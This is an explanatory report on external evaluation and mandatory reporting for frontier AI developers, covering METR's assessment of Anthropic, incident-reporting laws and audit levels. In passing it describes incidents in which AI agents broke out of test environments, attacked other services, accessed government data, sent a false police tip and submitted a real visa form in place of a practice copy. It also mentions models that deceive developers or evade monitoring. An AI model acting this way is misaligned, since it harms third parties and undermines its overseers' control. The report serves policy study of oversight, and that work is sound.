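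In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them around twelve times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. The staff on the project still disagreed at the end, but most had come to accept the estimate of about two.

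### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about a hundred pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the public version, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. METR also included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

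Some redactions were hard to describe without giving away what they covered. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story on KSL, reports that the redactions also limited how far METR could share more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, the limits on algorithms, compute or data that might slow progress. METR reported that it had seen no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next twelve months. It also said that it had changed its mind several times as more detailed information arrived and was not confident in the result, so readers would especially want to see its reasoning.

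The redacted evidence often allowed several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. METR therefore concedes that it did not achieve transparency about the evidence, and that the public must rely on its judgment far more than is ideal given the stakes. A competent reader's short verdict would have been nearly as good as the evidence if the evidence had pointed clearly one way, but here informed readers could disagree.

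Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day of publication. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026), he wrote that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions and that many of them matched his own. He accepted that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check.

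He gave two reasons for it: details of what was driving the speedup are commercially sensitive, and publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He said Anthropic had probably got this trade-off right and was still assessing it.

The second reason is serious, because a technique that doubles the pace of AI research could harm everyone if it spread, and anyone who wants AI development to slow down should not want it published. But both reasons justify the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which applied to a given passage. Some of the redacted evidence may be useless to rivals and merely awkward for Anthropic. METR can tell when that is the case, and its right to comment on the redactions is the only protection readers have against it.

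The argument about giving competitors a roadmap also applies only to publication. A government office or a second evaluator could see the full hundred pages and check METR's reading of them without informing a competitor. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the assessment depended on them. He suggests that Congress should seek the full report.

It is also unclear how far Anthropic reported against its own interest. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published, and investors might welcome evidence that its models were improving twice as fast as before. The finding was less convenient for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called in September for the industry to slow down. McCandlish said that work on the assessment began earlier in the year. Whatever its motive, a company will find rapid progress easier to disclose than a failed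 safety test, so Anthropic's openness about its progress is weak evidence that it would be equally open about a failed test.

### The public risk report and the private one

METR also compared what Anthropic had told the public with what the company knew internally. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. It had become less confident in that assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models (Benzinga, 2026).

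METR read the public report, a private version and other non-public data. KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic's sentence about its research could still be true, because the two organisations measured different things. Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared it with the company's earlier pace. Suppose the pace doubled, from 1 to 2, and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, so AI made the work about 1.7 times as fast. On these rough figures, Anthropic could have been right that AI had not yet doubled its speed. METR's estimate is also for October, two months later. METR criticised the impression that the public report gave as a whole.

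No one who had only the published text, including a rival or regulator, could have discovered that its account was too mild. METR had both versions, so it could warn readers about this even though it could not show all of its reasons.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October 2026, while the assessment of research speed was still under way, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement that would give six METR employees company laptops, office space, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. McCandlish stressed in November that the assessment had begun well before this arrangement and was not part of it. The two have very different redaction terms.

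Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks, except for customer data, material covered by lawyer-client confidentiality, and details of model architecture. METR may publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

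Press accounts differ on how those three categories apply. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* gives them as the grounds for redaction. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, describes them as things that the METR team does not see at all. The difference is important for compute. Anthropic named compute and training as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish, but neither is among the three categories. If the categories exclude them, METR could publish much of the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from the November assessment. If "narrow" turns out to include anything that might help a competitor, the new terms will differ little from the old ones in practice.

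Anthropic has described three tiers of evaluator.

- In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.
- In the middle tier, they receive more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
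- In the top tier, they have access similar to an employee's, with publication rights like those of the middle tier. METR is the only member.

Anthropic also works with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. It set out four conditions for evaluating frontier models. Evaluators need the expertise to recognise when a test has failed, for example because a model is only pretending to behave well. They also need sufficient access, freedom to publish, and independence from the developer. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* lists holding the developer's shares and receiving its funding among the things that would disqualify an evaluator. Because SecureBio needs approval, the lowest tier does not yet meet the condition on publishing. Anthropic acknowledged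 this to Reuters, describing its other partnerships as being at an early stage and saying that it would consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the review.

Earlier in the same week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had published a proposal that developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose any redactions and limits on access. The order of events suggests that bargaining, and perhaps publicity, improved the terms, although nobody outside the talks knows why Anthropic became more open.

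Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. The physical arrangement and the purpose of finding problems before they reach the public are similar, but the powers are very different. Bank examiners work for a public authority that can order the bank to change its conduct, and the bank can neither choose nor remove them. Anthropic chose METR, which can publish a warning but cannot enforce it. METR does have more freedom to publish than examiners, whose findings about individual banks normally stay confidential.

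Staffing is another difference. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that large banks have whole teams of rotating examiners, while six people would spend most of their time keeping up with an AI company's internal documents. He still prefers the arrangement to having none. With so few people, METR's team may publish nothing about some part of the company's work only because nobody had time to look there.

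### The terms compared

| | Pilot with four companies (February–March 2026) | Assessment of Anthropic (August–October 2026) | Embedded staff at Anthropic (from October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Best internal models and their chains of thought; non-public information on capabilities, internal use and monitoring | Internal research data, including training compute; about fifteen interviews | Tools on a par with the company's risk teams; no customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture |
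| Exit | Silent, until a company approved its first non-public fact | No legal duty to take part | No legal duty to continue |
| Redaction | Any non-public information; METR noted only what it judged highly relevant | Any non-public information; METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether findings depended on them | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may dispute a redaction publicly |
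| Right to publish | Companies could not block the joint report | METR could publish its overall conclusions on risk | Anthropic has no veto |
| Funding | No payment; free access and tokens from companies | No payment; free access and tokens from companies | No payment; Anthropic supplies laptops and office space |

Developers gave up control of the conclusions first and kept control of the evidence much longer. Anthropic has only now agreed to limit its control of the evidence, and nobody has yet seen those terms applied to a report with bad news. Such a report would also test whether a developer stays in the arrangement, because the companies have conceded least on their freedom to leave. Anthropic could not stop METR from publishing an assessment, but no law would prevent the company from ending the arrangement afterwards.

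The table also shows that some companies have given METR more access than others. Google and Meta have given no access on a comparable scale beyond the pilot. OpenAI let one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend three weeks testing the system that monitors its internal agents. METR reported in October that they had found a number of new weaknesses. An earlier three-week exercise at Anthropic had a similar result. OpenAI has promised to admit embedded evaluators as well, according to UA.News.

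Each company chooses its own evaluators, and experts told Reuters, in CNA's report, that this raises concerns about the evaluators' independence. This is less worrying in METR's case because it was willing to publish the May 2026 review. But a developer that disliked METR's findings could still look for a more lenient evaluator and truthfully tell its customers that an outside body had examined its models.

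## The case for reporting required by law

Google and Meta have given METR much less access than Anthropic has, and Anthropic can end its arrangement at any time. A law would apply to every developer above a threshold, including those that don't yet cooperate with any reviewer and those that would stop cooperating once they had bad news. Supporters also expect a law to set common definitions, protect honest companies from competitors that stay silent, and punish false reports.

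### What a duty adds

California's legislators cited uneven disclosure as a reason to act. In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), they credited the major developers with publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but added that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". New York's legislators adopted nearly the same finding. Neither legislature named a company or gave figures to support it.

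The incidents of 2026 provide more specific evidence, mostly of late disclosure. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. In June, another OpenAI agent got into data held by Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*.

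A legal deadline can shorten only the time between discovery and report. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Most of the delay came before the company knew, and only better monitoring would have removed that part.

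Reporting can also put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors keep quiet. Anthropic itself told the State Department about its model's visa applications, and the White House task force then used the case to warn the whole industry. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, said that officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and stop it from happening again, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A competitor that had found something similar and said nothing would have escaped this attention. If the law required both to report, the company that came forward would no longer be the only one to face questions, and its managers could tell shareholders that they had been legally obliged to report.

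This protection depends on companies expecting those that stay silent to be caught, but outsiders can detect an omission no more easily than under a voluntary scheme. California tries to address this by protecting employees who report. Staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents may tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a violation or a substantial danger to the public, and the company may not punish them or bind them to silence by contract. Large developers must also have a channel for anonymous internal complaints and give the person who complained monthly updates. New York's act has no such provisions.

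A law can also require companies to use a common definition of an incident, which makes their reports comparable. A voluntary body can write a definition too, but companies outside the body need not use it, and members can leave if the definition becomes inconvenient.

California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years, so the evidence should still exist if the Attorney General later suspects that a redaction hid something other than a secret.

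### A federal duty that lasted fifteen months

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 created the first US requirement to report on frontier training. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to tell the government about their current and planned training, their protections for the training process and model weights, and the results of adversarial safety tests. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and total computing power.

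The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. By January 2024 the duty to report to the Commerce Department was in effect, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ* (2024). The department was also proposing that American cloud companies report foreign customers that trained powerful models.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make developers' reports quarterly. Each company would say whether it planned to train a covered model or build a covered cluster in the next six months. The department would then send questions, and the company would have thirty days to answer. Officials could revise the questions without going back to Congress, which would have met one of the main objections to a statute.

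The department never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes him setting out on his first day to free AI from government constraints. The duty had lasted less than fifteen months, too short to show whether regular reports would have been useful. Its revocation showed that a president can end a reporting duty in a day if it rests only on an executive order.

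### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so they can give notice before training ends. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

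Developers must also keep a technical file on each general-purpose model, with exceptions for some open models. The file includes the training compute, the training time, and information about the data and energy use. For a model with systemic risk, it also covers the developer's tests and their results. The Commission's AI Office can ask for the file at any time, and for further information it needs to check compliance. Developers must publish a separate summary of the training data.

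The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but it doesn't set a deadline in days. Companies can sign a code of practice as one way to show compliance, and the code gives them two to fifteen days to make a first report, depending on the type of harm. Signatories also send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before releasing it.

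Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they ignore a request for information or give an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Covering incomplete answers is important because leaving out a failed test is easier than lying about it. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

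The European approach depends heavily on officials asking for the right information. They can adapt their questions as they learn, but developers keep much of the information to themselves until officials ask for it. An office with too few technical staff could learn little even if it had strong legal powers.

### California and New York

California's act covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by moving work to later stages of training. Inference compute doesn't count. A company is a "large frontier developer", with more duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

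New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) at first defined large developers by compute. An amendment changed the definition to one based on revenue and brought the law closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

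Both states use compute to decide who must report, but neither requires a company to report how much it used. The company only has to know that it is above the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

The two states define a *critical safety incident* in the same four ways:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
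- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents to which the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

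Only the case of deception can warn officials before anyone is hurt. The theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it leads to injury or death, although a thief could use the weights for years. Kolt and colleagues' voluntary scheme covers such thefts even when no one is hurt.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours, and this period can start earlier, when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Developers therefore have less room to delay reporting by continuing to investigate. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the difference between the deadlines significant. In both states, a developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, if the incident poses an imminent risk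 of death or serious injury.

The first report need only include the date, why the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. Developers may amend it later. Neither state requires an analysis of causes by the first deadline, which partly addresses the Frontier Model Forum's concern about short deadlines.

Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. A company in California may specify another reasonable schedule by writing to the state. In New York, a different schedule requires the office's agreement.

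California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security. California's act does not list the internal-use summaries among the documents the office may share this way. New York's office may send both incident reports and summaries to other government bodies, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets it decide whether to consider those risks. Both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws.

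| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who must report | Developers of general-purpose models; more duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Same as California |
| Compute | Notice within two weeks of the threshold; figure in the technical file | No figure required | No figure required |
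| Incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Other confidential material | Technical file and further information on request | Summaries of internal-use risk, every three months by default | Same as California, with the schedule agreed by the office |
| Recipient | European Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
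| What may go further | Exchange with national authorities under confidentiality rules; public list of models with systemic risk | Incident reports to other public bodies; yearly anonymised totals from 2027 | Incident reports and summaries to other public bodies; yearly anonymised totals from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

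California sends its yearly totals to the legislature and the governor, and New York sends its totals to the governor and legislative leaders. In both states, the office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity or public safety.

A company with €10 billion in annual turnover could be fined €300 million in Europe but at most $1 million for a single violation in California. It might prefer the California fine to the publicity from an honest report, though a lawsuit by the Attorney General would also bring publicity.

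The state fines also apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains above 10²⁶ operations, which could be a well-funded start-up that has not yet sold much, must report incidents but cannot be fined under these provisions for failing to report them. For such a company, the duty to report an incident is not much stronger than a voluntary commitment.

New York has given its office more ways to fill gaps in reporting. The office can consider additional reporting requirements, including information about what happened after an incident, without a new statute. Large developers must register every two years, disclose their main owners and pay a share of the cost of administering the act. Operating without a current registration costs $1,000 a day. The office also publishes a list of registered developers, so others can see who has not registered.

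### The failed cyberattack test under these laws

The company in the running example trained its model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, thirty times the European threshold. If it planned to sell the model in Europe, it would have had to notify the Commission before release, and probably before training ended. California and New York would count it as a frontier developer but would not require it to report how much compute it used.

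The failed test is not a critical safety incident in either state, because nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive its developer. It may not even count as evidence of a catastrophic risk, because the model was helping a person with a cyberattack. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, and expert help to a person counts only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

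A company could therefore leave this result out of the summaries it sends to either state and still comply, unless its own safety framework commits it to reporting more. In Europe, the result belongs in the technical file, which the AI Office can ask to see, and a company that has signed the code should report it before release. The American laws would do more to make companies report disasters than to make them tell officials about tests that might help prevent one.

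The bill also lets companies decide most of what goes in their public reports. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill sets no particular standard for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Two companies could comply and still describe their tests in ways that outsiders cannot compare.

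### Washington since September 2026

No general federal law requires developers to report dangerous behaviour in their models. According to a Reuters explainer on CNA, a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public unless the behaviour involves a data breach, harms consumers or investors, or falls under an industry-specific rule. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. That rule would apply to Anthropic once it sells shares to the public, but it is designed to protect investors and would not cover most failed tests.

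As of September, the White House's new framework for overseeing advanced models included no process for companies to publicly report incidents that models caused before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The administration planned to keep the framework secret.

The task force seemed to change this in October, when it stated that reporting was a duty. The duty also covered remedying incidents, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), and Stan reports that the task force's leaders warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated". But the statement named no penalty. About a week later, Clayton was still citing the visa applications as a reason the task force was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that no such rule yet existed. The task force has until early 2027 to make its recommendations.

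Federal agencies have done more to define incidents than to impose duties. On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains their new term, *control incident*, as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. If an attacker tricks the agent, that does not count as the agent's own departure from its task. A *near-miss* is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

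The visa applications would probably qualify under the broad definition. According to Hoefer, Anthropic's model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form and submitted that. Neither state's definition would probably cover the episode. American developers are therefore bound only by a narrow definition and can ignore the broad one.

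State law could make voluntary federal guidance binding on the companies that opt in to it. California and New York may each accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of their own incident rules if its reporting standards are equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses this route violates state law if it then fails to meet the federal standard. However, a company that preferred the narrow state definition would have little reason to opt in. New York would still require a copy of each report.

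By November the administration was emphasising incentives. According to CNA, the task force discussed national standards for incident reports and ways to encourage operators of critical infrastructure to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. Accounts of the proposed relief differ. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, describes a request that agencies limit liability for twelve months so that AI companies would report cybersecurity incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences were overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks. If Geller is right, the relief would do little to encourage a developer to report what its own model had done.

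Emil Michael, the defence official who is designing the reporting system, wants a framework that would give the public confidence in AI companies. He said in November that the alternative was "535 legislators" writing a regulation that could "kill the industry" (The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). Some legislators have already proposed rules. One bill before Congress in September would require companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Another proposal would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that companies were taking reasonable precautions. The first bill is closer to what supporters of mandatory reporting want, because it would cover warning signs as well as injuries.

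Australia has gone further in principle. After the Services Australia incident, its government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review. One was to consider requiring developers to report incidents, including improper behaviour by a model, within fixed periods. The government has agreed only to consider this requirement and has not yet imposed it. It will also consider allowing independent assessments of models and creating a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. Prime Minister Albanese said a new AI safety regulator would be set up.

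### Compelled speech and trade secrets

American reporting laws also face constitutional objections. The most important test so far concerns AB 2013, a separate California law in effect since January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources and types and whether it contains personal information or protected intellectual property, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have published summaries to comply.

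Elon Musk's xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, in December 2025 over the state's law requiring disclosure of generative AI training data. The company argued that the law takes its property without compensation by destroying the value of its trade secrets, violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and is too vague. In a motion quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI said the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it develops and trains its models.

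In March 2026 a federal district court refused to block the law while the case continued. The court accepted that xAI had grounds to sue, because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against the company, but it found the property claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. To win, xAI would have to show that the information it must publish is a trade secret. This is difficult without revealing something about the secret, though courts can hear such evidence in private.

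Whether a reporting law survives a free speech challenge depends largely on how closely judges examine it. LawAI explains that the government regulates a company's speech when it compels the company to publish information about its products. Courts are most suspicious of laws that make people express opinions, and most lenient toward laws that require factual, uncontroversial information about something a company sells, as long as the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. The lenient approach is called the *Zauderer* test, after a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertising.

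In a passage quoted by Reason (2026), the district court treated the disclosures as commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a model. However, Judge Bernal examined the law more closely than courts traditionally examine such requirements, and he cautioned that xAI might have "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later in the case, according to Lawfare.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and the law remained in effect. Outside groups supporting California filed their briefs in July 2026. One of these, *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), argues for the *Zauderer* test. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, also supports greater transparency. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems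 and that transparency laws can weaken that control. CAIDP expected a decision later in the year. Legal experts fear that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger other transparency laws, including some that legislators have not yet passed, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

When a company must report a secret to a state office rather than publish it, the claim that the state has taken its property is weaker, as long as the office protects the secret. But the argument on speech that persuaded the district court is weaker too, because a report that customers never see can't help them choose a product. The state would have to rely on its need to oversee a dangerous technology.

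The First Amendment can apply to a reporting law even if the government keeps the reports confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order blocking a California requirement that online businesses assess how their services might harm children, although the state would have kept those assessments confidential. The court objected that the law made companies give opinions on a contested subject. Incident reports that give a date and describe what a model did are mostly factual, so a law requiring them should be easier to defend than one requiring companies to summarize how likely they think their models are to cause a catastrophe.

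## The case for required checks by auditors and cloud providers

The reporting laws in Europe, California and New York depend mainly on what developers write about themselves. Officials can fine a company for a false or missing report, but only if someone notices the problem. One response is for the law to require outside checks by private bodies. An auditor would examine the company from the inside, and a cloud provider would report on the computing power it rents out.

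*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for private auditors partly because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough people who understand frontier models. Another reason it gives is the risk of concentrating power, since governments already regulate the industry, enforce the rules and make national security policy. Under its proposal, private firms and non-profits would do the audits, while governments would set minimum standards for auditors, supervise them and punish negligent ones.

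Secrecy is another reason to prefer a private body. A public office that held a developer's files might leak them, pass them to its own military, or use them against a company that had annoyed the government. An auditing firm has fewer uses for the files and would lose clients if it leaked them. But it is also a target for hackers, and its defences are probably weaker than an intelligence agency's. The case that private auditors would not misuse secrets is therefore stronger than the case that they could protect them.

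Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research. These organisations would get more work if governments adopted the paper's proposals. The paper does discuss at length how auditors have failed in other industries.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as one in which an outside body uses deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Because the reliability of the result depends on what the auditor saw and what it took on trust, they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

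| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; chains of thought; written statements from the company; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the inner workings of key models; samples of training and test logs; compute records; internal safety documents; interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
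| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; detailed compute accounts; authority to examine any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspections at short notice; several independent audit teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in established cryptography |

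In the running example, an auditor at a higher level would be more likely to discover the company's failed cyberattack test. An AAL-1 auditor would run its own tests and might find the same weakness, but it would mostly accept the company's account of its internal testing. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's tests and read samples of the logs, which could expose a company that had reported only its good results. It would miss the failed test if the record was outside the sample. An AAL-3 auditor could read any log, and an AAL-4 auditor would also check whether someone had altered the logs.

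Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first audits at that level. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. METR's later work on Anthropic's research speed had some features of AAL-2, such as compute data and staff interviews, but it covered only one subject.

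The paper estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. A company that spends hundreds of millions on a training run could afford any of these. Finding auditors is harder than paying for them, because the specialist non-profits and government institutes probably employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI.

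An audit can also be correct about what it covered and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*. For example, the auditor may test the public model while a riskier one runs internally, or the company may relax a filter the week after the audit. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A well-protected public service may also distract from poor protection of the model's weights, which a thief could run without any of the safeguards. The paper therefore recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including its hardware and how it makes decisions, and that certificates lapse when something important changes.

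If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it has not seen, as financial auditors do. The board and senior executives would get the full report, and in some cases regulators would too. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

Brundage and colleagues firmly recommend that governments require audits of the AI services they buy, especially for health and defence, but stop short of recommending that the law require every frontier developer to undergo audits. They admit that a purchasing rule would miss developers that sell nothing to governments. Their account of the costs is an argument for going further, because if only careful companies pay for audits, those companies are at a disadvantage and the riskiest ones remain unexamined.

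### Illinois requires audits and California regulates auditors

Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It applies to the same large developers as California's law. From 1 January 2028 or 90 days after first qualifying as a large developer, whichever is later, each developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

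The auditor must be competent, have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and whether the developer's internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. The auditor's report must explain each departure from the act and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary, and send a copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years.

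The audit mainly checks whether the company has kept its own commitments. The act requires a developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but lets the developer choose the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous and the safeguards that then apply. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must at least cover risks from internal use of models, which gives the auditor a reason to look beyond released products.

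Illinois also relies on auditing standards for frontier AI, which hardly exist yet. Brundage and colleagues find no generally accepted criteria detailed enough to audit against. The act doesn't set an assurance level either, so one auditor might spend three weeks reading policies and another six months checking logs, and both could report that the developer had substantially complied.

A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The first penalty is about the same as the estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit, so a company deciding on money alone would have little reason to prefer a thorough audit to none, and more reason to buy a cheap one.

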